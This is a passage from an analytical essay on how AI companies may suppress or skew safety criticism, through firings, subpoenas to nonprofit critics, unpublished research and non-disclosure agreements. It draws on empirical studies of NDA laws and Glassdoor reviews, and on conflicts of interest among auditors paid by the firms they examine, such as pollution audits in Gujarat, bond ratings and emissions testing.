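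In both cases OpenAI accused safety staff of mishandling information they had shared with outside researchers, gave the public no specifics, and denied acting because of their views. But Aschenbrenner's account took about two months to become public, while the 2026 letter took a week. He also described a particular document and line, so readers could at least judge whether the offence he described sounded serious, though OpenAI could still have had other evidence.

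A second case makes a pretext only slightly more plausible, because companies also dismiss leakers who have nothing to do with safety. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information. OpenAI's accusation did not ruin Aschenbrenner, though most researchers could not expect to recover as he did. He wrote a widely read series of essays on AI and started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

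### Subpoenas to outside critics

A lab can put legal pressure even on people who have never worked there and haven't signed its contracts. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to non-profit groups that had criticised its plans. NBC News counted at least seven recipients that October, including the Future of Life Institute.

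Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a small AI policy group, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law, which was then before the legislature with Encode's support. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed OpenAI's restructuring.

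OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind it. He also said that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them. Calvin and Johnston both said Musk did not fund their groups.

It was reasonable to ask at least some of the recipients about Musk's money. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and it would be relevant to the case if a rival had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI. But that concern explains the requests for funding records much better than the requests for a list of journalists or messages about a state bill. The requests may have been so broad because lawyers tend to ask for far more than they expect to get. The Midas Project, unlike Encode,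 had not taken part in the lawsuit.

Whatever OpenAI intended, responding to a subpoena costs a small charity a much larger share of its income than sending one costs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover his group and that one of them cited the subpoena. OpenAI could also demand its critics' private messages, while critics who were not parties to the lawsuit had no matching right to OpenAI's. A former employee who had spoken to The Midas Project in confidence had to wonder whether her name would be on the list.

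The subpoenas did not silence Calvin or Johnston, whose complaints about being subpoenaed reached far more people than their usual work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, then posted that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. OpenAI disbanded his team four months later but made him chief futurist, so the remark apparently did not end his career. It is still striking that someone so senior saw a risk in such mild criticism.

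### Research that stays unpublished

A company doesn't need to rebut a finding it never releases. In 2024, Kokotajlo complained about the influence of OpenAI's communications staff on research. Similarly, in late 2025, anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy and preferred to release favourable ones. At least two researchers had left over such concerns. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*.

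Kwon answered in an internal memo. He did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but he argued that it was "not just a research institution". Because it also puts AI into the world, he wrote, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes, so it should build solutions as well as point out problems.

This is a sensible view of what a company should do about job losses. As a rule for publishing research, it would skew the published findings even if every paper were accurate, because the company could release good news at once but would have to hold bad news until it had a solution.

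The evidence that OpenAI held back unfavourable findings is limited. The sources were anonymous, and a company may shelve a study because it is weak or unfinished. In 2023 OpenAI researchers published *GPTs are GPTs*, which described the occupations most exposed to AI, so the company had not always avoided the subject. Testing the allegation would require a list of the studies OpenAI started, their results, and which ones it released, and only OpenAI has that list. Cunningham could not simply publish a shelved study after leaving, since the company would presumably still own the data.

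OpenAI might treat safety research differently from economic research, but in both fields outsiders can find mistakes only in papers they know about, such as those a lab publishes. Even an outside evaluator may need the lab's permission to publish its findings.

### Disputes that never become public

Critics may stay silent if they expect the company to reply in a way they can't answer. A researcher thinking of writing about a rushed launch knows that the company could call her account incomplete or mention an investigation into how she handled data, and she has to consider how readers would react.

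Suppose readers initially think there is a 50% chance that she is right. If the company would deny her claim whether or not it was true, they should ignore the denial and stay at 50%. But if they believe the company would deny a false claim 90% of the time and a true one only 30% of the time, the denial lowers their estimate to 25%. She would have taken a career risk, and most readers would doubt her, so she may say nothing even if her account is entirely true.

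The effect is worst for the best-informed critics. A critic who describes a particular meeting makes a claim the company can deny, and she can't show the notes she relies on. A complaint about "the culture" is harder to deny, so many critics keep their statements vague. People then fault them for offering no details, as Platformer did with the "Right to Warn" group.

The disputes that outsiders see are therefore not typical. Suppose there are 100 disputes over safety at AI labs, and 20 depend on public documents and 80 on internal ones. If critics go public in half of the first group and 5% of the second, outsiders see 14 disputes, 10 of which involve public documents. They would conclude that critics can usually prove their case, even though 80% of all the disputes depend on evidence critics can't show.

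George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides in a lawsuit can predict who would win, they tend to settle, so the cases that reach trial are disproportionately close ones. Something similar may happen with disputes at AI labs. A company with an embarrassing weakness in its position has a reason to offer money and a confidential agreement, and a critic with a weak complaint has a reason to drop it. The public would then hear mostly about ambiguous cases like the dismissals of October 2026.

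This selection can distort the record in either direction. Quiet settlements of strong complaints make a lab look better than it is, while weak complaints that nobody pursues spare it some unfair criticism. Nobody outside the labs knows how many complaints of each kind there are. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". If she meant people whose departures never made the news, outsiders have heard neither their side nor the company's.

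## Evidence from employer-review sites

If contracts keep critics quiet, criticism should increase when a legislature weakens those contracts. Three US states weakened such contracts in 2019 and 2020. Current and former employees there were already rating companies from one to five stars and reviewing them on the website Glassdoor, so economists could compare reviews written before and after the changes.

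*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) makes that comparison. It uses "NDA" for any broad agreement that stops workers from sharing information, because companies often mix non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms and the data could not separate them. The results therefore reflect both.

### What the three laws changed

The laws still let employers protect trade secrets, but employers can no longer use certain contracts to hide unlawful conduct. The details come from an earlier draft of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022):

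| State | In force from | What employers can no longer hide | Contracts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Old and new contracts that workers sign to get or keep a job, or to receive a raise or bonus |
| New Jersey | March 2019 | Details of discrimination, retaliation or harassment claims | New employment contracts |
| Illinois | January 2020 | Alleged unlawful employment practices | New contracts that the employer imposes without bargaining |

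All three laws also forbid retaliation against workers who reveal what the law now lets them reveal.

### Comparing states and industries

A simple before-and-after comparison of Californian reviews would be misleading because the state also introduced new harassment rules and raised its minimum wage around the same time. These changes probably improved some jobs, which would have raised ratings.

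To separate the effect of laws against broad NDAs from that of other new laws, Sockin and colleagues compared industries within each state. In a 2017 survey of 33,000 American workers, 41% of those in construction were bound by an NDA, compared with 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Other new laws applied to both industries, but a law against broad NDAs should matter more where NDAs are common. If NDAs had been suppressing criticism, ratings should fall in professional services relative to construction after such a law passed.

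Ratings in the two industries might also have diverged for reasons unrelated to the law, so the researchers subtracted the change in the same gap in other states. Suppose that in California, ratings rise by 0.05 stars in construction and fall by 0.05 in professional services, a relative drop of 0.10. If the relative drop in other states is 0.02, the remaining 0.08 is the estimated effect of the law. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares periods, industries and states.

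I chose those numbers to match the 2022 draft, which used about 3.7 million reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021. In that draft, an industry with 10 percentage points more NDA coverage had an estimated drop 0.027 stars larger. For the average industry, where about 60% of workers have an NDA, this implies a drop of 0.16 stars, or roughly 5% of the average rating. The published estimate is about 6%. Both percentages assume that the trend stays linear down to an industry with no NDAs, and the data include no such industry. The evidence that NDAs suppress criticism is thus stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the effect.

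### What reviewers wrote

Glassdoor asks reviewers to list a job's "pros" and "cons" separately, which makes it possible to see whether good and bad news responded differently. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), from the research centre where Sojourner works, gives the published results:

- The average employer rating fell by about 6%.
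- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The "cons" section became about 8% longer, while the "pros" section stayed the same length.
- Advice to management, an optional part of the review, rose by 6%.
- Reviewers became less likely to hide details about themselves.
- Ratings of different employers in the same labour market spread further apart.

The increase in harassment mentions is small in absolute terms. Fewer than 2% of reviews in the 2022 draft used any of the relevant words, so a 24% rise means roughly one more such review in every 200. The contrast between "pros" and "cons" is more informative, because both sections should have grown if reviewers had just started writing more. Workers had apparently been holding back bad news but not good news, which is when the speaking-rate formula produces a positive skew.

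Some of the change came from people who had already been posting. Among reviewers who left more than one review, Sockin and colleagues estimated in the draft that the laws lowered ratings by about 11%. Before the laws, these people had apparently posted reviews that were more favorable than their opinions. Lab employees who post cheerfully about their work could be doing the same, so counting them as satisfied may miss complaints they left out.

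Reviews also became more useful. About 16% of reviews with one to three stars left out the writer's job title, and the draft estimates that the laws reduced that share by 23%. A complaint about managers is more useful to a software engineer if she knows that another engineer wrote it.

### Could something else explain the drop?

The result might reflect worse workplaces rather than freer speech. Sockin and colleagues cannot tell when the events in a review happened, so they cannot rule this out. They think this is unlikely because a company that can no longer hide misconduct has less reason to tolerate it.

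deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, found some support for this in an early draft that covers 13 states with laws limiting NDAs. They compared branches of the same company in states with and without such laws. Working conditions improved where the laws applied, judging by measures such as injuries, safety violations and hours. If workplaces got better while reviews got worse, the reviews must have become more candid. But the two studies cover different sets of states, and most of the 13 laws were narrower than California's.

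The #MeToo movement is another possible cause, since it encouraged people to speak out about harassment shortly before the laws took effect. Ratings in the three states' high-NDA industries fell after the press exposed the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, but the drop faded within months, well before the laws began. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and the 2022 draft attributes 20–30% of the effect to this coverage. That portion may reflect people learning about their rights rather than a change in the contracts.

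The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. The researchers assigned the laws to three states at random 500 times, and about 5% of the runs produced a drop in ratings at least as large as the real one. Ratings fell clearly in California and Illinois but not in New Jersey, which fits the laws fairly well because New Jersey's covers the fewest kinds of conduct.

### Why silence helps the worse employers

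Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute. Broad NDAs had inflated those companies' ratings the most.

Suppose two employers each have 100 staff who want to post a review. At the better one 10 of them are unhappy, and at the worse one 40 are. If everyone posts, job seekers see 10% negative reviews for the better employer and 40% for the worse. If both employers use contracts that stop four out of five unhappy people from posting, the better employer has 2 negative reviews out of 92, or 2%, and the worse has 8 out of 68, or 12%. Both look better than they are, and the gap between them has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 10. A job seeker who also cares about pay or location might reasonably ignore a gap that small.

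The better employer has lost most of its advantage in recruiting, even though its own reviews improved. Job seekers lose too, because they are more likely to end up at the worse company. Economists call this harm an externality because neither the better employer nor the job seeker has a say in the contract that causes it.

The evidence that ratings spread out is weaker than the evidence that they fell. In the 2022 draft, one measure of the spread between employers rose by 3% and another by 13%, but the figures also fluctuated before the laws. In the published version, the drop was concentrated among low-rated companies, which also suggests that the spread widened.

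deHaan and colleagues argue that widespread NDAs eventually hurt even the companies that use them. When most employers silence their critics, a lack of complaints says little about any of them. Job seekers then have to search for longer, and a company that improves its working conditions gets less credit for doing so. In the states that limited NDAs, companies filled vacancies faster and kept more of their staff. A single company may still find it costly to drop its NDAs, because it exposes itself to criticism while job seekers have trouble verifying that it has done so.

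That is a problem for a lab that wants to stand out by letting its staff speak. Candidates can check Anthropic's written commitment on safety concerns. But if they ignore it and assume that every lab has similar contracts, they will learn little from an absence of complaints at Anthropic.

The laws also had a drawback. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied more than 50,000 American startups and found that laws weakening NDAs in harassment cases reduced startups' hiring of women by about 8%, mostly in junior jobs and at small firms. Some startups may have avoided hiring people they thought might complain. An AI lab that could no longer silence critics might similarly avoid hiring likely ones, which would leave the public record as positive as before.

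### The reviews that job seekers want most

Critical reviews are rarer and more useful than favourable ones. In *What's the Inside Scoop?*, Sockin and Sojourner (2020) looked at which Glassdoor reviews readers marked as helpful. Readers preferred the more negative ones, regardless of the company's size or their opinion of their own employer. The main exception was people voting on reviews of their own employer, who tended to favour praise if they liked the company.

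This does not prove that job seekers get too little bad news. People may care more about avoiding a terrible job than about finding a slightly better one. They can also get good news elsewhere, such as from job advertisements, whose text resembled positive reviews more than negative ones. But studies of product reviews have found no such preference for criticism, so something about jobs seems to make criticism especially valuable.

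Fear of retaliation probably makes criticism scarcer. People who wrote negative reviews were more likely to hide their job title or location, especially if they still worked for the company or if it was small. The same person also hid more when writing a harsher review. Hiding these details can protect a reviewer, but readers found such reviews less helpful.

Pay is a poor substitute for this information. Sockin and Sojourner used software to sort the text of reviews into topics and estimated how much readers valued information on each one. Companies that paid more than others for similar workers tended to do worse on the topic readers valued most. They deliberately left the topics unlabeled, so calling this one "culture" would go beyond what they found. Still, a generous offer from an AI lab does not imply that the hard-to-observe parts of the job are good too.

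### More bad news in the press

Glassdoor reviews are short and anonymous, so people worried about a lab's conduct may prefer to talk to a reporter. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) tested whether the laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois made that easier. It compared press coverage from 2018 to 2021 of companies based in those states with coverage of companies based elsewhere.

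Negative articles on non-financial subjects increased, and positive ones did not. More articles cited employees or anonymous sources, particularly in stories about legal trouble. Coverage of earnings and other financial matters did not change, as one would expect, since the laws did not change protections for trade secrets. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the negative articles, so investors seem to have gotten new information from them.

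The increase came from companies with large workforces and from those that already got a lot of press attention. A large staff makes it harder to trace a leak, and reporters have more reason to pursue a famous company. OpenAI and Anthropic are famous. But even at a company with thousands of employees, only a few people may have attended the meeting a reporter wants to know about, which could make a leak easier to trace.

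### Volunteers are not always too positive

Contracts are only one influence on who posts a review, and some other evidence does not support a simple positive skew. Glassdoor makes some visitors write a review before they can keep reading, a policy it calls "give to get". *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, compares people who had just faced this demand with everyone else, using 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016.

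The other reviewers, treated as volunteers, gave more extreme ratings in both directions. They were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five, after adjustment for differences between the two groups. Overall, this produced a slight positive skew of 0.035 stars. *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017), a Glassdoor study of reviews from the same years, also found that the policy produced fewer extreme ratings.

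An average difference of 0.035 stars is much smaller than the effect of the NDA laws, which was around 0.2 stars if one applies the published 6% to an average rating of about 3.5. The two figures measure different things, though. Prompting someone to write a review overcomes laziness but doesn't remove her NDA or her fear of being identified. Prompted reviews could therefore also be skewed positive, and comparing them with volunteered ones would not reveal this skew.

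Marinescu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 639 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Some participants could choose whether to rate their main employer, while others had to rate it to get paid. Without any further incentive, people who had to rate gave an average of 4.02 stars, against a reported 2.30 in the group with a choice. The lower figure seems to count people who declined as giving zero stars, which would make the negative skew look larger than it was. A third of that group declined, so those who did rate probably gave an average of about 3.45.

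Even after this correction, the volunteers were more negative than the people who had no choice. The researchers suggest that the two datasets may disagree because employers can encourage staff to post favourable reviews on Glassdoor, but couldn't influence an experiment they didn't know about. An AI lab's critics might likewise be more willing than its supporters to answer a stranger's questions, if they felt safe.

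In the experiment, participants who had to rate their employer also gave lower ratings if they first read that their review would help others make good employment decisions, perhaps because they did not want to lure anyone into a bad job.

### Employers that ask for good reviews

Glassdoor bans companies from paying for reviews but lets them ask employees to write some. Sockin and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation into employers that boosted their ratings, in some cases through review campaigns before Glassdoor announced its workplace awards. Such a campaign increases the share of satisfied employees who post reviews, and every review can be sincere.

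Companies asking for favorable reviews does not seem to explain the effect of the NDA laws. A company whose rating had just fallen would have more reason to ask, which would hide some of the drop. Sudden bursts of reviews can be a sign of a campaign, but the laws did not make bursts more common, and ratings still fell when the researchers left out reviews from these bursts.

Companies can also pressure reviewers. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote about them. Most failed, but the lawsuits may still discourage worried employees from posting. One employment lawyer advised companies to have all new staff sign NDAs and to answer an unwelcome review with "a strong letter to the employee reminding them of their confidentiality obligations".

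### What the labs' pages contain

Glassdoor's *Anthropic reviews* showed an average of 4.2 stars from 27 reviews in June 2026, and Glassdoor's *OpenAI reviews* showed 4.1 from 100. Both averages are above Glassdoor's overall average of about 3.5, but readers can learn little about safety from either.

There are only 27 reviews. *What's It Like to Work at Anthropic?* (2026), a page on the jobs website Built In, lists about 2,500 employees in April 2026, so the reviewers make up at most about 1% of the staff, and less if some of them have left. If opinions of Anthropic vary as much as Glassdoor ratings in general, the average rating from a random sample of 27 would have a margin of error of about half a star either way. The reviewers aren't a random sample, so the actual error could be larger.

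A few reviews can move such an average. On a simple calculation, one more one-star review would bring Anthropic down to 4.1, level with OpenAI, and ten more five-star reviews would raise it to 4.4. There is no evidence that either lab has organised a review campaign, but a small one would be enough to change its rating. An effect of around 0.2 stars, the size Sockin and colleagues found, could not be detected at a single lab.

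Ratings from smaller groups are even less reliable. Glassdoor's *OpenAI Software Engineer reviews* had six reviews and showed 100% approval of the chief executive, Sam Altman. About a week later, it still had six reviews but showed 30%. Six equally weighted answers can't produce 30%, so Glassdoor presumably weights them in some way.

Most of a sample of seven reviews posted between November 2024 and May 2026, four about Anthropic and three about OpenAI, discuss pay, talented colleagues and long hours. A one-star review of Anthropic complains of "temper tantrums by managers". Only one of the seven uses the word "safety". That four-star review, posted on Glassdoor in May 2026, calls Anthropic the "Best place for safety research" but does not say whether anyone acts on the research.

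In the most relevant of the seven reviews, from May 2026, an OpenAI software engineer gave the company one star and wrote that its leaders "change the course where the competition blows". The review doesn't mention safety, but if it is accurate, it matters to a safety researcher because a company that copies its rivals' plans may also copy their launch dates. However, it is one angry person's opinion, and another reviewer in November 2025 gave OpenAI five stars and praised its support for "ethical AI research".

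Glassdoor's form may partly explain this lack of detail. It asks for separate ratings of career opportunities, pay and benefits, culture and values, senior management, and work-life balance, but not of how the company handles safety concerns. Glassdoor also tells reviewers not to post confidential information. An employee who wanted to describe an overruled safety warning would have to put it in a section meant for general complaints and leave out the confidential details that made it convincing.

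Candidates who don't read Glassdoor may get the same material from a chatbot. Stoller (2026) reports in *Job seekers are asking ChatGPT what it's really like to work* that job seekers now do this, which amplifies whatever employees have posted online. The Built In page on Anthropic summarizes chatbot answers. It lists a "perceived tension between safety principles and commercialization" among the company's weaknesses but doesn't say who perceived it, and a chatbot repeating a complaint is not additional evidence for it.

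### How far the findings apply to AI labs

The studies give good reason to expect that contracts which threaten critics will make a lab's public record too favourable. They do not show by how much, and the published 6% would be a poor estimate for any particular lab.

**Most safety complaints are about lawful conduct.** The NDA laws protect a worker who reveals harassment or an illegal hazard, but usually not a researcher who says that managers launched a model too early. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so its NDA law has protected many of their staff for as long as they have worked there, but OpenAI was still asking departing employees for non-disparagement promises in 2024. Workers who break no contract also have limited protection. EPI's *Was it something I said?* explains that American employers can generally fire people for a bad reason or none, including for something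 they said.

The laws may also have made workers more willing to complain about lawful conduct. In the 2022 draft, ratings fell for career opportunities and senior management, where most complaints don't involve crime. Workers often don't know exactly what their contracts or the law allow, so a well-publicised new right might encourage them to speak more freely in general. If so, California's SB 53 could make lab employees more open about safety even where it doesn't protect them. The effect would be hard to detect because the largest labs have so few reviews.

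**Safety staff are easy to identify from their reviews.** "Alignment researcher, San Francisco" might describe a few dozen people at a lab, and mentioning one project could narrow that to three, whereas a software engineer at a large bank is one of thousands. Sockin and Sojourner found more concealment at small firms, and a safety team is like a small firm in this respect, even at a large lab. The skew on Glassdoor could therefore be worse for safety than for pay or workload, which any employee can complain about without being identified.

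**Lab staff are unusually well paid.** Companies that pay more for similar workers tend to get higher ratings, so a lab's rating partly reflects pay. Wealth and unvested shares may also affect how freely lab staff speak, but the average worker in these studies had much less of both, so the results can't show whether they make staff speak more or less freely.

Reviewers want different things from the job, so an engineer who loves shipping quickly may give a lab five stars for habits that a safety researcher would object to. Even if every employee posted an honest rating, the average would measure job satisfaction rather than safety culture. A lab with excellent pay and kind managers could earn 4.5 stars even if nobody listened to its safety team.

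## Evidence from auditors paid by the firms they audit

An outside professional who examines one thing ought to be more reliable than Glassdoor reviewers, who are volunteers rating their whole job. But in most industries the firm being examined chooses and pays the examiner, as AI labs usually do with their outside evaluators. Researchers have studied how this arrangement affects reports on factory pollution, corporate bonds, car emissions and company accounts.

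### How a report can lean without a bribe

Suppose five audit firms all work honestly, but some are stricter than others. Three would fail a particular borderline factory and two would pass it. If a regulator picked the auditor at random, the factory would pass 40% of the time. If the factory picks the auditor and knows the firms' reputations, it will pass every time, even though no auditor has lied or changed their mind. After a few years the lenient firms will have most of the clients, and the strict ones will have to relax or close.

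Auditors also have reasons to favor a client after being hired. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) describes a theory in which auditors charge less than cost in the first year, while they learn a new client's business, and earn the money back later. The auditor therefore loses expected profits if the client leaves. Some auditors also sell the client consulting, which can act as a legal reward for a favorable report. Others come to like the people they audit and believe their explanations too easily.

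A standard definition of audit quality is the probability that an auditor discovers a serious error in the accounts and also reports it. Discovery depends on skill and access, and reporting depends on independence. Suppose an auditor discovers 60% of errors and reports 90% of those, or 54% of all errors. A closer relationship with the client might help the auditor discover 75% of errors but lead them to report only 72% of those. The auditor would still report 54% of all errors, so a researcher who counted only reported errors would conclude that the relationship did no harm.

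### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many hired a private audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's water and air, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator thought the audit reports so unreliable that it gave them little more than a formal review, even though auditors needed fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

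Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
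3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the staff would visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To find out how truthfully auditors reported under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants towards the end of the second year. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare each auditor's reading with an independent reading of the same pollutant, taken at the same place and nearly the same time.

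Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from a boiler chimney. The repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

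The pattern held across all the pollutants:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The last row is calculated from the trial's figures and assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one. Under the old rules, a reader who knew that 56% of readings were within the limit could be only 66% confident that a reading with a favourable report was clean. A clean reading was about 1.5 times as likely as a dirty one to get such a report, compared with about 7 times under the new rules.

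False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

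Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

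Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the trial, adds that academic auditors recheck the work.

### What the trial could not separate

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the repeat checks. Without those checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

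The evidence on the bonuses is weaker because the researchers did not randomise them. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

The new rules did not improve reporting merely by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen it than at plants that had. So an evaluator's honest reporting under one contract is limited evidence of how it will report under another.

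Italy provides a cleaner test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayors there used to appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's term expired (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). Because towns switched at different times, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Towns with randomly drawn auditors ran better budgets and repaid more debt, and the effect was largest where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors.

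The Italian evidence is indirect because it measures the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Vannutelli also found larger improvements where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests a drawback of random assignment. It prevents a mayor from choosing a friend, but it may also replace an auditor who knew the town well with one who doesn't.

### Bond ratings after the borrowers began to pay

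A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's until it began charging issuers instead of investors, after which the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

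This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but not that it made them less accurate. The benchmark was Moody's, which the borrowers were already paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared ratings from the same period with what later happened to the companies. It found that agencies that charged borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Borrowers may have told an agency more once they had a contract with it, and some of that information may have been good news.

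Both accounts could be partly right. An agency might learn more about all its clients and still be too generous to the most profitable ones. Repeat checks in Gujarat could settle such a question within weeks, but ratings are harder to check because most bonds never default, and those that do may take years.

Charging the people who use ratings does not guarantee neutrality either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulated investors may have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so some would like a risky, high-yield bond to get a better rating than it deserves.

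### Car owners who shop for a pass

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. They can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract customers by being lenient, since a driver whose car passes may come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. A garage's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each extra rival within 0.2 miles. Since 7% of cars fail, that is roughly one more pass for every 100 cars that would have failed.

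Each rival's effect is small, but the details make leniency a convincing explanation:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so could not lose customers, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- New garages, which most needed customers, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did.
- Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to shop around, got no significant extra leniency.
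- The effect appeared in older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and was close to zero in newer ones.

The total amount of cheating may be much larger. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the cars that the new standards should have put at risk of failing passed immediately, before their owners could have done much to repair them.

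Garages in New York could not win customers by charging less, yet competition from rivals still made them more lenient. This helps with the question that Gujarat left open, because it shows that removing price competition is not enough if customers can choose who examines them. Similarly, having more AI evaluators would not necessarily make evaluations stricter if the labs could choose among them.

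### Why financial auditors may do better

Auditors of company accounts have more to lose than garages do. If a company collapses soon after a clean audit, investors can sue the auditor and other clients may leave. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. The United States then set up a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine those auditors.

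Many studies have tested whether money from clients corrupts audits, usually by checking whether auditors do worse work for clients who also buy tax advice or consulting from them. Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 such studies, published between 1985 and 2022. The most common result was no significant link between selling these services and actual audit quality, although most of the British studies found worse audits. Several studies found better audits when the auditor also gave tax advice, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the client. Investors tended to trust audits less when the auditor had sold other services, even though the evidence of actual harm was weak.

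Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Fees paid to auditors for designing financial software or helping with internal audits did not predict corrections. According to a review by Quick and colleagues, fees for unspecified services predicted more corrections, and fees for tax advice were associated with fewer.

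These results are evidence against the view that every extra payment leads to a more favorable report. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if clients stopped choosing and paying their auditors, because the clients in these studies did both, whether or not they bought consulting. The studies compared auditors who had one financial tie to a client with auditors who had two, whereas the Gujarat trial removed the main tie altogether.

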